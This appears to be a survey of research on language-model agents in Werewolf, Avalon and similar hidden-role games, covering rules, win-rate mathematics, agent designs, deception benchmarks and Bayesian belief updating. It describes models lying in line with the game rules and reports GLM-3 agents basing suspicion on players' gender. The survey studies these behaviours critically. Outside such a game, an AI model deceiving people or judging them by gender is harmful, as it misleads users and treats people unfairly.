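# Language-model agents in Werewolf, Avalon and other hidden-role team games

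## The games and how a language model plays them

Hidden-role games, also called social deduction games, are party games in which players secretly belong to opposing teams and use talk, votes and actions to work out who is on which side. Usually a small team whose members know one another hides within a larger team whose members mostly know only their own role. The literature calls these teams the informed minority and the uninformed majority. Werewolf and Avalon are the main examples here. Since 2023, researchers have used large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, as players because so much of the play happens in ordinary language. *A Survey on Large Language Model-Based Social Agents in Game-Theoretic Scenarios* (Feng, Dou and colleagues, 2024) classes these as communication-focusing games, in which what a player says is itself a move.

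### A night and a day in Werewolf

*Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) uses a seven-player version with two werewolves, three plain villagers and two villagers with special roles, the Seer and the Doctor. The werewolves know each other, so they know that the other five players are on the villagers' side. Everyone else knows only their own role.

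On the first night, the werewolves choose to kill player 5. Player 3, the Seer, checks player 2 and learns that player 2 is a werewolf. The Doctor protects player 7 without knowing whom the werewolves have chosen. If the Doctor had protected player 5, nobody would have died. In the morning, a moderator announces that player 5 is dead, and the six survivors speak in turn. Player 3 has valuable information but cannot prove it. Announcing it would give the werewolves a reason to kill player 3 the next night, and player 2 could respond by claiming to be the real Seer and calling player 3 a liar. After the discussion, everyone votes or abstains, and the player with the most votes leaves the game.

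The villagers win once both werewolves are out. The werewolves win as soon as they equal the other side in number, so the first vote is close to decisive. If the players vote out player 3, two werewolves face three opponents and need only one more successful kill to win.

Mafia is the same game under another name, with citizens in place of villagers.

### A game of Avalon

Avalon replaces the killing with missions. *Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games* (Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) describes a five-player version with three good players and two evil ones. Each evil player knows who the other is. One good player, Merlin, also knows who is evil, and one evil player is the Assassin.

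In each round, a leader proposes a team of two or three players, depending on the round, and all five players vote on it openly. If a majority rejects the team, the next player proposes one. Otherwise, the players on the team secretly choose success or failure. Good players must choose success, but evil players may choose either, and a single failure makes the mission fail. Everyone sees how many failures there were but not who chose them. For example, if players 1 and 5 go on a mission together and it fails, everyone learns that at least one of them is evil, and player 1, if good, knows that it is player 5.

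Evil wins if three missions fail. If three succeed, the Assassin gets one guess at Merlin's identity, and evil still wins if the guess is correct. Merlin therefore has to guide the good side without appearing well informed. In an example from *AVALONBENCH* (Light, Cai and colleagues, 2023), one player interprets a failed mission correctly, names both evil players and proposes exactly the right team. The Assassin correctly guesses that this player is Merlin, because an ordinary good player would not have been so accurate.

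The rule for refused team proposals in Avalon differs between studies. In the version Serrino and colleagues use, evil wins after five refused proposals in a row. In *AVALONBENCH*, the fifth team goes on the mission without a vote.

The same research also covers three related games. *AMONGAGENTS* (Chi, Mao and Tang, 2024) turns Among Us into a text game. Crewmates on a spaceship try to finish their tasks while impostors kill them, and players argue in meetings called when someone finds a body or presses an emergency button. In Secret Hitler, liberals and fascists elect governments that pass policies, and the fascists can also win by getting one particular hidden player elected chancellor late in the game. Blood on the Clocktower, which language models have played in tournaments, gives nearly every player a different power, allows private whispers and lets the dead keep talking. In some variants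 of hidden-role games, such as One Night Ultimate Werewolf, roles can change hands during play.

| Side | Knows at the start | Can talk privately | Wins when |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Werewolves | Each other, and so everyone's team | At night, in some versions | They equal the villagers' side in number |
| Villagers, Seer, Doctor | Own role only | No | Both werewolves are out |
| Avalon, evil | Everyone's team, but not who Merlin is | No | Three missions fail, or the Assassin names Merlin |
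| Avalon, good | Own role only, except that Merlin knows who is evil | No | Three missions succeed and the Assassin misses Merlin |

The werewolves' private communication, shown in the private-talk column, can be very limited. In Werewolf Arena, a widely used program, they can't confer at night. *Even More Deception* (2026), which builds on that program, explains that a single werewolf chooses the victim without consulting the other, so that the pair cannot get stuck in disagreement. In the version described in *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), the werewolves vote one after the other, and the second sees the first one's vote.

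Teammates win or lose together, so a dead villager still wins if the villagers win. In *Mafia*, Braverman, Etesami and Mossel (2008) assume that players don't care about staying alive as long as their group wins. Language models don't necessarily play this way, so the *Game Arena* prompt includes an instruction to put team victory above individual survival. Because players can win after dying, survival is a poor measure of skill. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues tracked how often key players such as the Seer stayed alive, but decided against relying on the number because sacrificing a key player is sometimes the best move for the team.

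### Why the small team has a chance

The werewolves are outnumbered from the start, but they would usually win if the game had no special roles. Braverman and colleagues worked out how small a mafia can be and still have a fair chance of winning.

In a game with no Seer or other special role, the players vote someone out each day and the mafia kills a citizen each night. The citizens' best strategy is to vote out a player at random. To do this, everyone names a number at the same moment, and the sum's remainder after dividing by the number of players determines who is voted out. The result is random if even one player picks their number at random, and the citizens can carry the vote as long as they hold a majority. No cleverer plan helps, because a mafia member can copy whatever a citizen would do under it. With R players, M of them mafia, the chance of voting out a mafia member on a given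 day is therefore M/R.

The theorem, stated roughly, covers a mafia of M = η√R members among R players, where η is a fixed positive number. For large enough R, the mafia's chance of winning lies between two bounds that depend only on η and are strictly between 0 and 1. The lower bound approaches 1 as η grows, and the upper bound approaches 0 as η shrinks. So the two sides have comparable chances when the mafia has about √R members, and a much larger mafia almost surely wins. In simulations, the odds were even when the mafia had about 0.643√R members, which is 64 among 10,000 players.

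The square root comes from a quantity that stays the same on average from one day to the next, M(M−1)/R. After a day and a night there are R−2 players left, and M has dropped by one with probability M/R, so the expected new value is

(M/R) · (M−1)(M−2)/(R−2) + ((R−M)/R) · M(M−1)/(R−2) = M(M−1)/R.

If M starts near √R, this quantity starts near 1, and it still averages around 1 when only a handful of players remain and luck decides the game. The same result is easier to see with a single mafia member, who must survive every vote to win. The probability of doing so among n players is (n−1)/n × (n−3)/(n−2) and so on. *A mathematical model of the Mafia game* (Migdał, 2010) shows that this product is close to 1/√n. That approximation ignores whether n is odd or even, but an odd total favours the mafia, so a lone mafia member wins 37.5% of the time among four players and about 40.6% among nine.

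In *A Theoretical Study of Mafia Games*, Yao (2008) objected that the upper bound in the theorem cannot exist, because a mafia that includes everybody is certain to win. I think the objection fails because "large enough R" may depend on η, and then that case never arises. Yao also derives separate bounds that support the square-root conclusion.

Villagers have worse odds in the small games that language models play. Suppose a game has seven players, including two werewolves, and no special roles. It starts at night, and the werewolves win once they equal the villagers in number. Six players reach the first vote, and a random vote eliminates a werewolf with probability 1/3. After another night kill, four players remain, and a random vote eliminates the last werewolf with probability 1/4. The villagers lose if either vote misses, so they win one game in twelve. With eight players, they win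 8/35 of games, or about 23%.

*Werewolf Arena* (Bailis, Friedhoff and Chen, 2024) reports a much lower villager win rate for eight players, 1.2% over 100,000 simulated games without any exchange of information. Part of the gap probably comes from the voting rule, because the game requires a majority to throw someone out and uncoordinated votes seldom produce one. In simulations where the Seer announced every werewolf found and the villagers believed it, the villagers won every game.

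Braverman and colleagues prove a similar result for large groups. If there is even one detective (their Seer), the mafia needs a fixed fraction of all the players to keep a comparable chance of winning, rather than a number on the order of the square root of the total. The detective's most useful knowledge is who the other citizens are. The detective checks players at random for a while, secretly sends the list of confirmed citizens to everyone on it, and then asks the other players to vote the detective out. Death reveals the detective's role, which proves the list genuine. The confirmed citizens can then coordinate in secret, much as the mafia does. The proof assumes secure private messages and anonymous votes, which villagers in the usual language-model games don't have.

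The villagers' special roles can still give them too large an advantage. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had one model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, play all eight seats for 500 games under each of several rule sets. Under standard rules the villagers won 73.4% of games, with the Seer coming forward at once and the Doctor protecting the Seer every night. The researchers then barred the Doctor from self-protection and from protecting the same player twice in a row, changed tied votes to eliminate nobody, and rotated who speaks and votes first. The villagers' win rate fell to 56.7%. Win rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless the rules match.

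### What the agent does on its turn

In this research, an agent is a language model plus the code that passes it information about the game and carries out its choices. Each seat has its own agent, and even when one model fills several seats, each agent sees only the information its role allows.

On the first morning, the code gives the model playing player 3 a prompt with the rules, its role ("you are the Seer"), its private knowledge that player 2 is a werewolf, a log of everything player 3 has witnessed, and an instruction to speak. The model first writes some private reasoning, perhaps about whether to come forward now or wait a night, and then writes a public statement. The code passes only the statement to the other players. When the vote comes, the model gets the updated log, reasons privately again and names a player. The *Game Arena* agents work this way, and most others use a variation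 of this method.

The early agents needed extra components, mainly because models in 2023 could read only a limited amount of text at once. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Large Language Models for Communication Games*, gave GPT-3.5 the last 15 messages, a few older ones that simple rules marked as informative, and a summary that the model wrote by answering questions about the game so far. They added advice drawn from earlier games and an instruction to think step by step. Light and colleagues had the model rewrite a running summary after each round, and used a second call to the model to turn a sentence such as "I would like to choose players 1, 3, and 4" into a move the game could execute. *Verbal Werewolf* (2025) assumed that current models could play from a plain prompt without these additions. In the older results, an agent may have misjudged an ally only because the relevant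 message had been left out of its prompt.

### What the record makes checkable

Lying is easier to study in these games than outside them because the program deals the roles and logs what each player sees. Researchers don't have to establish separately what was true and what the speaker knew. If player 2 falsely claims to be the Seer, they can tell from the log that player 2 knew the claim was false. If player 6 repeats the claim without having seen player 2's role, player 6 is mistaken rather than lying.

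*WOLF* (2025), a Werewolf benchmark, examines deception in individual statements. Each speaker labels their own statement as honest or not, every other player judges whether it was deceptive, and the program keeps a running suspicion score for each player. Bailis and colleagues tracked beliefs by asking players after each remark in a debate how they would vote at that moment, without letting the answers affect the game. In one debate, the Doctor kept suspecting the real Seer until another player defended the Seer.

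Real votes are a weaker guide to what a player believes. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found that players tend to settle on a common target during the discussion, and that a player may vote against its own judgement to keep its cover. Private reasoning is a better guide than votes, but it is still text that the model produced and may not fully explain why the model acted as it did.

### From AIWolf to the arenas

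Programs played these games long before language models did. AIWolf, a project that began in Japan, runs contests between Werewolf programs. Many early agents exchanged fixed phrases from a set protocol instead of conversing freely. The field gradually moved toward natural language. *An Implementation of Werewolf Agent That does not Truly Trust LLMs* (2024) cites work from a first AIWolf workshop on dialogue systems in 2019, and *Beyond What to Say* (2026) cites the natural-language division of the sixth international contest, in 2024.

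DeepRole, an Avalon program by Serrino and colleagues, does not use conversation. It keeps a probability for each of the 60 ways to deal the roles (five choices for Merlin, four for the Assassin, three for the other evil player) and updates them from proposals, votes and mission results. A deal that the evidence rules out gets a probability of zero, such as one in which both members of a failed two-player team are good. To choose its moves, DeepRole uses counterfactual regret minimization, a method from computer poker that repeatedly plays through the possibilities and shifts toward the actions that would have worked better. Neural networks estimate each side's chances so the search can stop before the end of the game. DeepRole learned only by playing against itself, and on a public website it outperformed human players both as a teammate and as an opponent. Since it did this without conversation,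 a high win rate alone does not show that an agent talks or listens well.

The first language-model agents were far from that level. In *AVALONBENCH*, GPT-3.5 on the good side won 22.2% of its games against simple rule-based bots, while a rule-based bot in the same position won 38.2%, even though the bots ignored both the conversation and the voting history. On the evil side, GPT-3.5 won 66.7%, slightly more than the bot's 61.8%.

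*Werewolf Arena* changed how speakers are chosen by having every player bid before each turn of the debate, from 0 ("I would like to observe and listen for now") to 4 (for someone who has been addressed and must respond). The highest bidder speaks, and a tie favours players whom the last speaker mentioned. In one game, after the Seer exposed a werewolf, both werewolves bid 4 while the rest of the village bid 0 or 2, so the timing of speech became evidence about who was on whose side. Bailis and colleagues also ran a small tournament in which Gemini 1.5 Pro beat GPT-4, partly, they suggest, because GPT-4's long and formal speeches made the other players suspicious. The final had only ten games, so it is weak evidence about the models.

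*Game Arena* has the scale that earlier studies lacked, with 31,472 Werewolf games among eight models available in February 2026. It also rates each model separately in each role, because a plain win rate mixes skill with luck in which roles a model is dealt. Gemini 3 Pro Preview ranked first and GPT-5 mini last. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning did worse specifically as the Seer. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues interpret this as difficulty sharing private knowledge without drawing suspicion.

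## Working out who is an ally from what players say

On the first morning of a Werewolf game, a plain villager has little evidence except what the players say. In the seven-player game described earlier, player 3 is the Seer and knows that player 2 is a werewolf, and player 5 has died in the night. Suppose player 3 claims to be the Seer and accuses player 2. Player 2 calls that a lie, claims to be the real Seer, and reports having checked player 6 and found no werewolf. Player 6, who really is a villager, finds it odd that player 3 came forward so quickly and wants more proof before anyone votes. A language model plays player 4, another plain villager, who speaks next.

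Player 4 can infer from this that at least one of the two claimants is lying, because only one player can be the Seer. The liar is probably a werewolf, since villagers rarely gain anything by pretending to be the Seer. Two of the five other survivors are werewolves, so a random vote hits one 40% of the time. Choosing at random between players 2 and 3 raises that to about 50%. Player 2 also looks more suspicious than player 3, having claimed the role only in reply to an accusation. Agents from 2023 and 2024 often didn't make these inferences unaided, so researchers split the task into smaller steps.

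### Keeping the important messages in view

GPT-3.5 has a short memory, so Yuzhuang Xu and colleagues gave it the latest messages plus older ones that scored highly under fixed rules. The message that tells an agent its own role scores 5, a death scores 4, and a statement that reveals or guesses somebody's role scores 3. Their version of the game includes a Witch, who can save one player with a potion and poison another, and using either potion scores 2. Everything else scores 1. In the example, the two claims to be the Seer would stay in player 4's prompt for days, while player 6's request for proof would soon drop out.

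The model then picks five questions to answer from a list of nine written for its role and adds two of its own. A villager's list includes who has claimed to be the Seer and whether to trust that claim. For each question, a small search model finds the most relevant messages in the agent's full memory, and GPT-3.5 answers in at most two sentences. It then writes a short reflection based on the recent messages, the high-scoring messages and these answers. For example, player 4 might write that players 2 and 3 claim the same role and that player 2 claimed it second. The reflection goes into the final prompt, which the model uses to reason and speak.

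An annotator who judged sampled outputs found more of them reasonable under the complete pipeline than under any reduced version. Without the high-scoring messages, an agent might treat a dead player as alive or forget a role that someone had already exposed. When GPT-3.5 wrote all the questions itself, agents in different roles asked similar general questions, such as whether anyone had been acting suspiciously. But the method mostly helps the agent remember what has happened. The model still judges who is an ally in a sentence or two of ordinary prose, and nothing forces it to commit to that judgement.

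### Believing a statement because of the speaker

Zelai Xu and colleagues built an agent that makes this judgement explicitly. It keeps a numbered record of players' statements and of facts, which are deaths, votes and its own night actions. For every other player, the model then gives the most likely role, a reliability score from 1 to 10, its reasoning, and the numbers of the items in the record that support it. The agent labels a player's statements "potential truths" only if that player's reliability is above 6, and otherwise labels them "potential deceptions". It drops statements that the model never cites as evidence.

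In practice the model doesn't supply the reliability score directly. The word confused it, since "reliability" could describe either the player or the guess about the player. The prompt asks instead for confidence in the guess, from 5 (random) to 10 (certain), and the program converts the answer:

- for a player whom the model takes for a non-werewolf, reliability = confidence;
- for a player whom it takes for a werewolf, reliability = 11 − confidence;
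- for a player whose role it marks as uncertain, the value is fixed at 6.

The agent classifies a speaker's statements as potentially true only if it judges the speaker to be a villager with a confidence of at least 7.

In the example, player 4 starts out undecided about everybody, and all three speakers' statements begin as potential deceptions. Suppose the model judges player 3 to be the Seer with confidence 8, citing the order of the two claims. Player 3's reliability becomes 8, and their accusation moves to the potential truths. If the model also judges player 2 to be a werewolf with confidence 8, player 2's reliability is 3, and their statement that player 6 is innocent stays among the potential deceptions, even though it is true. If the model had picked the wrong Seer, the same calculation would have left player 3's correct accusation among the potential deceptions, and the next round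 of deductions would have started from that error.

This design therefore ties belief in a statement to belief about the speaker's team. That is a sensible shortcut in a game where werewolves do most of the lying, but it doesn't account for a werewolf who tells the truth to gain trust or a villager who is honestly mistaken. It also makes early mistakes hard to correct. The module still helped. Against Zelai Xu's complete agent, which also uses reinforcement learning to choose among candidate actions, a version with only the deduction module won 22% of its games as the villagers, compared with 16% without the module.

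### Considering how one's own words will sound

A player who works out the truth can still lose by saying it badly, as the overly accurate Merlin in *AVALONBENCH* did. *Avalon's Game of Thoughts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem with a method called Recursive Contemplation, or ReCon. In the "first-order" step, the agent considers what other players know and want, and uses the game so far to update its guesses about everyone's role. It then thinks privately and drafts a speech. In the "second-order" step, it considers how each role on each side would take the draft, and revises both its thoughts and the speech before speaking.

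ReCon was designed for Avalon, but it applies easily to the example. Player 4 might reason that a real Seer has a motive to accuse a known werewolf, while an accused werewolf has a motive to claim the Seer's role. Player 4 could then draft the speech, "I believe player 3. Doctor, please protect player 3 tonight." On reflection, player 4 notices that the werewolves will also hear this and can kill somebody else. Player 4 revises the speech to say only that player 2 made the claim after the accusation and that player 4 will vote for player 2.

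Wang and colleagues give an example of a mistake this can prevent. In one Avalon game, the Assassin proposed swapping a good player for an evil one, claiming this would balance the team and help expose the evil side. An agent with ordinary step-by-step prompting accepted the argument and concluded that evil players could help the mission succeed. With ReCon, the agent recognized that the good side should avoid a "balanced" team.

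The agents were still not good at logic. In another game, the agent was Percival, a good player who sees two people, Merlin and the evil Morgana, without knowing which is which. One of the two proposed a team that included the other. The proposer had to be Morgana, because the real Merlin would never choose a team with a player he knew was evil, but the agent missed this.

ReCon's measured benefit also depends on whether the opposing side uses it. Wang and colleagues report large gains when the good side used ReCon and its opponents used ordinary prompting. When both sides used it, the good side won 19.4% of games, compared with 15.0% when neither did. They also had GPT-4 compare more than 2,300 individual responses, and it preferred ReCon's on all six criteria, including logic and concealment. These preferences are weaker evidence than win rates, because GPT-4 may prefer arguments that wouldn't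 persuade the other players.

The three methods are about equally useful. Zelai Xu and colleagues adapted the other two to their own version of Werewolf and had each method play the villagers against their complete agent. The reflection pipeline and the deduction module each won 22% of games and ReCon won 20%, compared with 16% for a model that simply reasoned and then acted. With errors of two to four percentage points, the differences among the three are too small to rank them. Speaking mattered far more than the choice of method, since none of the versions tested won more than 6% of games when the villagers' agents said nothing in the discussions.

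### Good deductions, poor decisions

In *AVALONBENCH*, GPT-3.5 won far fewer games on the good side than a simple bot. But when Light and colleagues asked players which side they thought everyone was on, GPT-3.5 was slightly more accurate than the bot (76.0% against 71.8%). They argue that the model could deduce identities from discussion but couldn't turn its deductions into decisions.

The bot chooses teams directly from its deductions. In a five-player game, a good player without special knowledge faces six possible ways to place two evil players among the other four. The bot lists all six and crosses out any that the mission results rule out. If players 1 and 2 go on a mission and it fails once, they can't both be good, so five possibilities remain. The bot then proposes or approves only the teams most likely to contain no evil player. When two teams look equally safe, it prefers one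 that overlaps with an earlier successful team. A language model that reaches similar conclusions about the players still has to choose a team in a separate step, and it can choose one that is unsafe by its own conclusions.

The accuracy figure also somewhat overstates the model's ability. With two evil players out of five, calling everyone good would score 60% if the measure counts all five players, as its formula implies. GPT-3.5 scored 60.7% when the game had no discussion. One saboteur can make a mission fail, so being mostly right isn't enough. A player with an independent 0.76 probability of being right about each of the other four is right about all of them only about a third of the time (0.76⁴ ≈ 0.33).

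Part of the apparent skill came from other players' carelessness. As the Assassin, GPT-3.5 identified Merlin in 8% of its guesses without discussion and 66.7% with it. Light and colleagues suspect that the models gave away their identities as they talked. In one logged discussion, an evil player openly praised a proposed team as a good choice for Evil. The sample was also small, at 30 GPT-3.5 games per setting, so the gap in win rates is only about twice its standard error.

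However, other experiments show the same gap. Zelai Xu and colleagues studied player 4's situation, in which two players claim to be the Seer. Without reinforcement learning, their agent abstained from voting 69% of the time, even though at least one claimant had to be a werewolf and abstaining helps the werewolves control the result. They illustrate the general problem with 100 games of rock-paper-scissors, in which GPT-4 correctly reasoned every time that it should choose at random but chose Rock too often.

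In a worked example from Yuzhuang Xu and colleagues, the agent errs in the opposite direction. Playing the Witch, it states twice in its answers to the questions that it lacks the information to use the poison and should wait. In its reflection, it lists four suspects and again recommends gathering more information. It retrieves advice from past games to use its potions "wisely". It then chooses to kill player 1, partly to learn more. Each step is plausible by itself, but the decision contradicts the assessment it was supposed to be based on.

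Writing down a bad assessment of other players' roles can make an agent play worse. In *Strategy Adaptation in Large Language Model Werewolf Agents*, Nakamori, Huang and Cheng (2025) had GPT-4o-mini rate from 0 to 4 how likely each other player was to hold each role. Villagers with no other changes won 60% of games without these ratings and 45% with them. Villagers who switched between a supportive and an aggressive style won 80% without the ratings and 73% with them. For the werewolves, the ratings raised the win rate in both comparisons, from 40% to 57% and from 52% to 60%.

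With only 30 games per setting, none of these differences is reliable on its own. The pattern makes sense, though, because the werewolves already know who is on which team and need only guess who the Seer and Doctor are. When villagers rated an actual werewolf, they gave only about 30% of their points to the werewolf role, close to the 2/7 (about 29%) they would have given by spreading points according to how many players hold each role. Nakamori and colleagues suggest that this low accuracy held the villagers back. The ratings contained almost no information, but the prompt presented them as something to act on.

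### Judging human players

Language models that play one another leave easier clues than people do. In *Long-Horizon Dialogue Understanding for Role Identification in the Game of Avalon*, Stepputtis, Campbell and colleagues (2023) tested models on 20 six-player games between humans. The games contain 2,384 messages, about 119 each, roughly twice as many as in comparable collections of Mafia and Werewolf games. Players communicated only by text chat, so the transcripts aren't missing any cues from voice or body language.

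In a 2023 test on Avalon, models had to label every player as good, evil or Merlin. They saw the chat, the public record of teams, votes and missions, or both. In one version they read the whole game up to that point. In the other they read one round at a time and carried forward only a list of labels for the six players, which saves space but loses the reasons for each label. If a model wrongly marks player 2 as good in the first round, it can't reread the remark that misled it. Even the best models tested did worse than human players. At the time, the length of a conversation was still a serious obstacle in itself.

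In *Enhance Reasoning for Large Language Models in the Game Werewolf*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) moved most of the judging from the language model to a separate network. They collected about 18,800 nine-player games from an online platform, including roughly 6,000 hours of speech, and built an agent in three parts. The Listener, a language model, summarises each speech and lists its claims about each player, such as a role or an accusation, without judging whether the speaker is honest. The Thinker, the separate network, decides what to do and what to say. It was trained first on the human games and then by playing against other versions of itself. The Presenter, also a language model, turns the Thinker's instructions into a speech. The Thinker also predicts every player's identity, and these predictions can differ from the claims it has the Presenter make in public.

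To test judgement alone, Wu and colleagues took 300 human games and put each system in the position of a plain villager just before the first vote of each day. Three of the other eight players are werewolves at the start, so a random vote would be right 3/8 of the time. The human villagers voted most accurately, and the Thinker came closest to them. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did well at naming the Seer and the Witch, who often reveal themselves, but their guesses about werewolves, who hide their role, were about as good as chance. The GPT models also mostly got worse as the days went by, while the Thinker improved. More conversation should help a villager, so Wu and colleagues suspect that the length of the speeches hindered the GPT models.

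The Thinker helped in complete games too. In mixed games between AI players, it raised GPT-3.5's win rate from 36.7% to 47.4%, and GPT-4's from 37.9% to 41.1% in a separate set of games. Better judgement about whom to suspect may explain only part of the gain, since the Thinker also chose the night actions and planned the speeches. When 13 people each played in games with eight of these agents, they won 40.5% of the time, compared with 46.9% and 45.3% for the two kinds of agent. People noticed that AI werewolves often voted together, which the other agents tended to miss.

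### Newer models and skilled players

*Beyond Survival* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares 15 models with skilled players in a televised Chinese Werewolf series. Its dataset, WereBench, covers more than 80 games and over 100 hours of video. In one test, a model receives only the public information available at a key moment in a game and answers a question from the viewpoint of the winning team's best player. It chooses among nine options, one of which matches what that player did. In a second test, the model casts the day's vote and names the players it thinks are on the other team. The vote is scored against the best player's vote, and the names against the true roles.

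| Model | Role questions | All five types of question | Same vote as the best player | Opponents identified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.0% | 72.0% | 73.3% | 56.1% |
| GPT-5 | 51.6% | 60.3% | 61.8% | 61.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 51.6% | 61.4% | 64.2% | 43.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 48.1% | 60.2% | 78.2% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 28.2% | 31.7% | 36.4% | 49.6% |

The models' ranking changes from column to column. GPT-5 identified opponents best but voted with the expert much less often than DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, and DeepSeek-R1 came second on the questions but was among the weakest at naming opponents. Identifying opponents and deciding how to vote were still separate skills in 2025. But a vote that differs from the expert's isn't necessarily a mistake, since votes can be tactical and more than one may be reasonable.

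GPT-5-nano, the weakest model, scored 31.7%, while random guessing among nine options would give 11%. Song and colleagues describe its score as close to random, but the gap shows that even this model had learned something useful from the discussion. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write the questions and the wrong answers, which people then checked, and this may partly explain its clear lead on the questions. Its lead disappears when models are scored on the votes and the true roles, which came from the games themselves.

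Models from 2025 could still be persuaded to disbelieve what they knew. In one game described by Song and colleagues, the Witch saved a villager from the werewolves' attack, then believed a werewolf who claimed to have been the target that night. To measure the effect of persuasive language, the researchers rewrote all the speeches as neutral summaries, keeping the public evidence the same. The combined score for voting and identifying opponents rose by 6.9% in relative terms for DeepSeek-R1 and 6.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but by only 1.3% for GPT-5. The first two models seem to have treated a forceful demand to vote somebody out partly as an instruction. However, their scores on the multiple-choice questions fell by about 5% with the neutral summaries. How players speak is also evidence about them, and the summaries removed some of it.

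Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 already have successors. But the 2026 *Game Arena* rankings measure winning, which depends on more than role inference, so they don't show how much of the gap to skilled human players remains.

### Suspicion from names and gender

Details unrelated to the game can sway a model. In *Ethical Considerations of Large Language Models in Game Playing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) assigned genders to players in seven-player Werewolf games between agents running on GLM-3, a Chinese model. They held the game state fixed, changed only the gender information, and recorded whether the agent changed its night target, its vote or its rating of another player's reliability. They varied the agent's own gender and the other players' genders in separate comparisons.

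The agents' behaviour changed most when they played werewolf or Guard (the equivalent of the Doctor). Some agents explicitly mentioned gender in their reasoning. One Guard, who knew nothing about anyone's team, decided to protect player 4 because he was the only other male player and a "potential ally". Another agent argued that player 5 was probably not a werewolf because she was female and the werewolves were male. The effect persisted when the researchers replaced the gender labels with gendered names.

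In agents that rate reliability, a bias like this can spread. If a name lowers a player's score from 7 to 6, everything that player has said moves from the potential truths to the potential deceptions, and later deductions start from the altered record. The model's stated reasons for suspicion may then mention only the player's statements. Checking the written reasoning for remarks about gender would miss such a case, but Zhang and colleagues' method of changing one detail and rerunning the same decision could reveal it. The comparison works only if the model answers consistently when nothing has changed, because an unstable model will also switch targets by chance. The experiment used a single older model, so it doesn't show how strongly the same cues affect newer ones.

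## Tracking suspicion with explicit probabilities

Most agents described so far judge other players in words or rough scores, and those judgements can easily stop matching the evidence. DeepRole instead kept a probability for every possible assignment of roles, but it ignored conversation. Later researchers combined this method with language models, which can interpret what players say.

### Learning from a mission

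After each event, a program of this kind revises its probabilities by Bayes' rule. For each possible deal,

P(deal | event) = P(deal) × P(event | deal) / P(event).

The program multiplies the old probability of each deal by the chance of seeing the event if that deal were true. It then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

Suppose player A in five-player Avalon is good and has no special knowledge. Two of the other players, B, C, D and E, are evil, which leaves six possible pairs. Each of the four belongs to three pairs, so from A's viewpoint each is evil with probability 0.5. B and C now go on a mission. Suppose an evil player on a mission sabotages it with probability f, independently of any partner.

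| Evil pair | Chance of exactly one fail card | Chance of no fail card |
| --- | --- | --- |
| B and C | 2f(1 − f) | (1 − f)² |
| One of B and C, one of D and E (four pairs) | f | 1 − f |
| D and E | 0 | 1 |

With f = 0.8 and exactly one fail card, the pair B and C gets a weight of 0.32, each of the four mixed pairs gets 0.8, and D and E get 0. The weights add up to 3.52. B belongs to the first pair and to two mixed pairs, so B is evil with probability (0.32 + 1.6)/3.52, or about 0.55. D belongs to two mixed pairs and drops to about 0.45. The failed mission changes these probabilities only slightly because it proves that B or C is evil, which was already true of five of the six pairs.

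A mission with no fail card is stronger evidence, lowering the probability that B is evil to about 0.24. But if f is only 0.25, the probability falls just to 0.45, because an evil player would have let the mission succeed three times out of four. With f this low, a single fail card also counts for more against B, raising the probability to about 0.64, because two evil players on the same mission will often play only one fail card between them.

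The rules of the game don't determine f. *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (2026), for example, prompts evil Avalon agents to choose success or failure "strategically", which leaves f up to them. DeepRole takes its equivalent of f from the strategies it computes for each role, and assumes that the other players follow those strategies. This assumption worked reasonably well even with people. When Serrino and colleagues put DeepRole on the good side with four humans, its probability for the true evil pair rose quickly in games where three missions succeeded, but in games where three missions failed, it had often settled on the wrong players.

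### What an accusation is worth

Statements can enter the calculation in the same way. It is easiest to work with odds, which are the probability that B is evil divided by the probability that B is good. The old odds are multiplied by a likelihood ratio:

P(statement | B evil) / P(statement | B good).

A ratio above 1 raises suspicion of B, and a ratio below 1 lowers it.

After the mission with one fail card and f = 0.8, the odds on B are 0.55/0.45, or about 1.2. D now says that B is evil. To find the ratio, A needs to know how often each side makes such accusations. Suppose a good D, who has learned something from the conversation, accuses B 40% of the time if B is evil and 20% if B is good. An evil D accuses an evil partner 10% of the time. A still needs to know how often an evil D accuses a good B.

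Given the mission result, D is evil in about 42% of the cases where B is evil and in half of those where B is good. The accusation therefore has a probability of 0.42 × 0.10 + 0.58 × 0.40, or about 0.275, if B is evil. If B is good, there are two cases to compare:

- If evil players rarely accuse good ones (10%), the probability is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15. The ratio is about 1.8, and B rises to 0.69.
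- If evil players often accuse good ones (60%), the probability is 0.40. The ratio is below 1, and B falls to 0.45.

The same accusation raises B's probability of being evil in the first case and lowers it in the second. At a rate of 35%, it would leave that probability unchanged. The accusation also lowers D's probability of being evil from 0.45 to 0.21 in the first case and raises it to 0.48 in the second.

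Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, measured how accusations shift models' beliefs. They took 1,224 messages that voiced suspicion or made an accusation in 200 Werewolf games between language models. An observing model on the villagers' side rated the accuser and the target from −3 (surely a villager) to +3 (surely a werewolf), then read the message and reported how much its beliefs had changed. Across 40 configurations of open-weight models, a direct accusation raised suspicion of the target by 0.98 points if the accuser was a villager and by 0.74 if the accuser was a werewolf. Suspicion of the accuser fell in both cases.

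When the observer already trusted the accuser, the target's score rose by about the same amount whether the accuser was a villager (0.94) or a werewolf (0.96). Yang and colleagues regard this as credulity, but the mistake is mainly in the earlier trust, since an observer who trusts two speakers equally has little reason to treat their accusations differently. The models' response to accusers they distrusted is harder to defend. A werewolf usually prefers to accuse a villager, so an accusation from a likely werewolf should make the target look less suspicious, yet on average the models became slightly more suspicious of the target.

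Stronger models come closer to this. In a smaller test of six frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6-sol, an accusation from a distrusted werewolf lowered suspicion of the target by 0.62, though one from a trusted werewolf could still raise it by 0.81.

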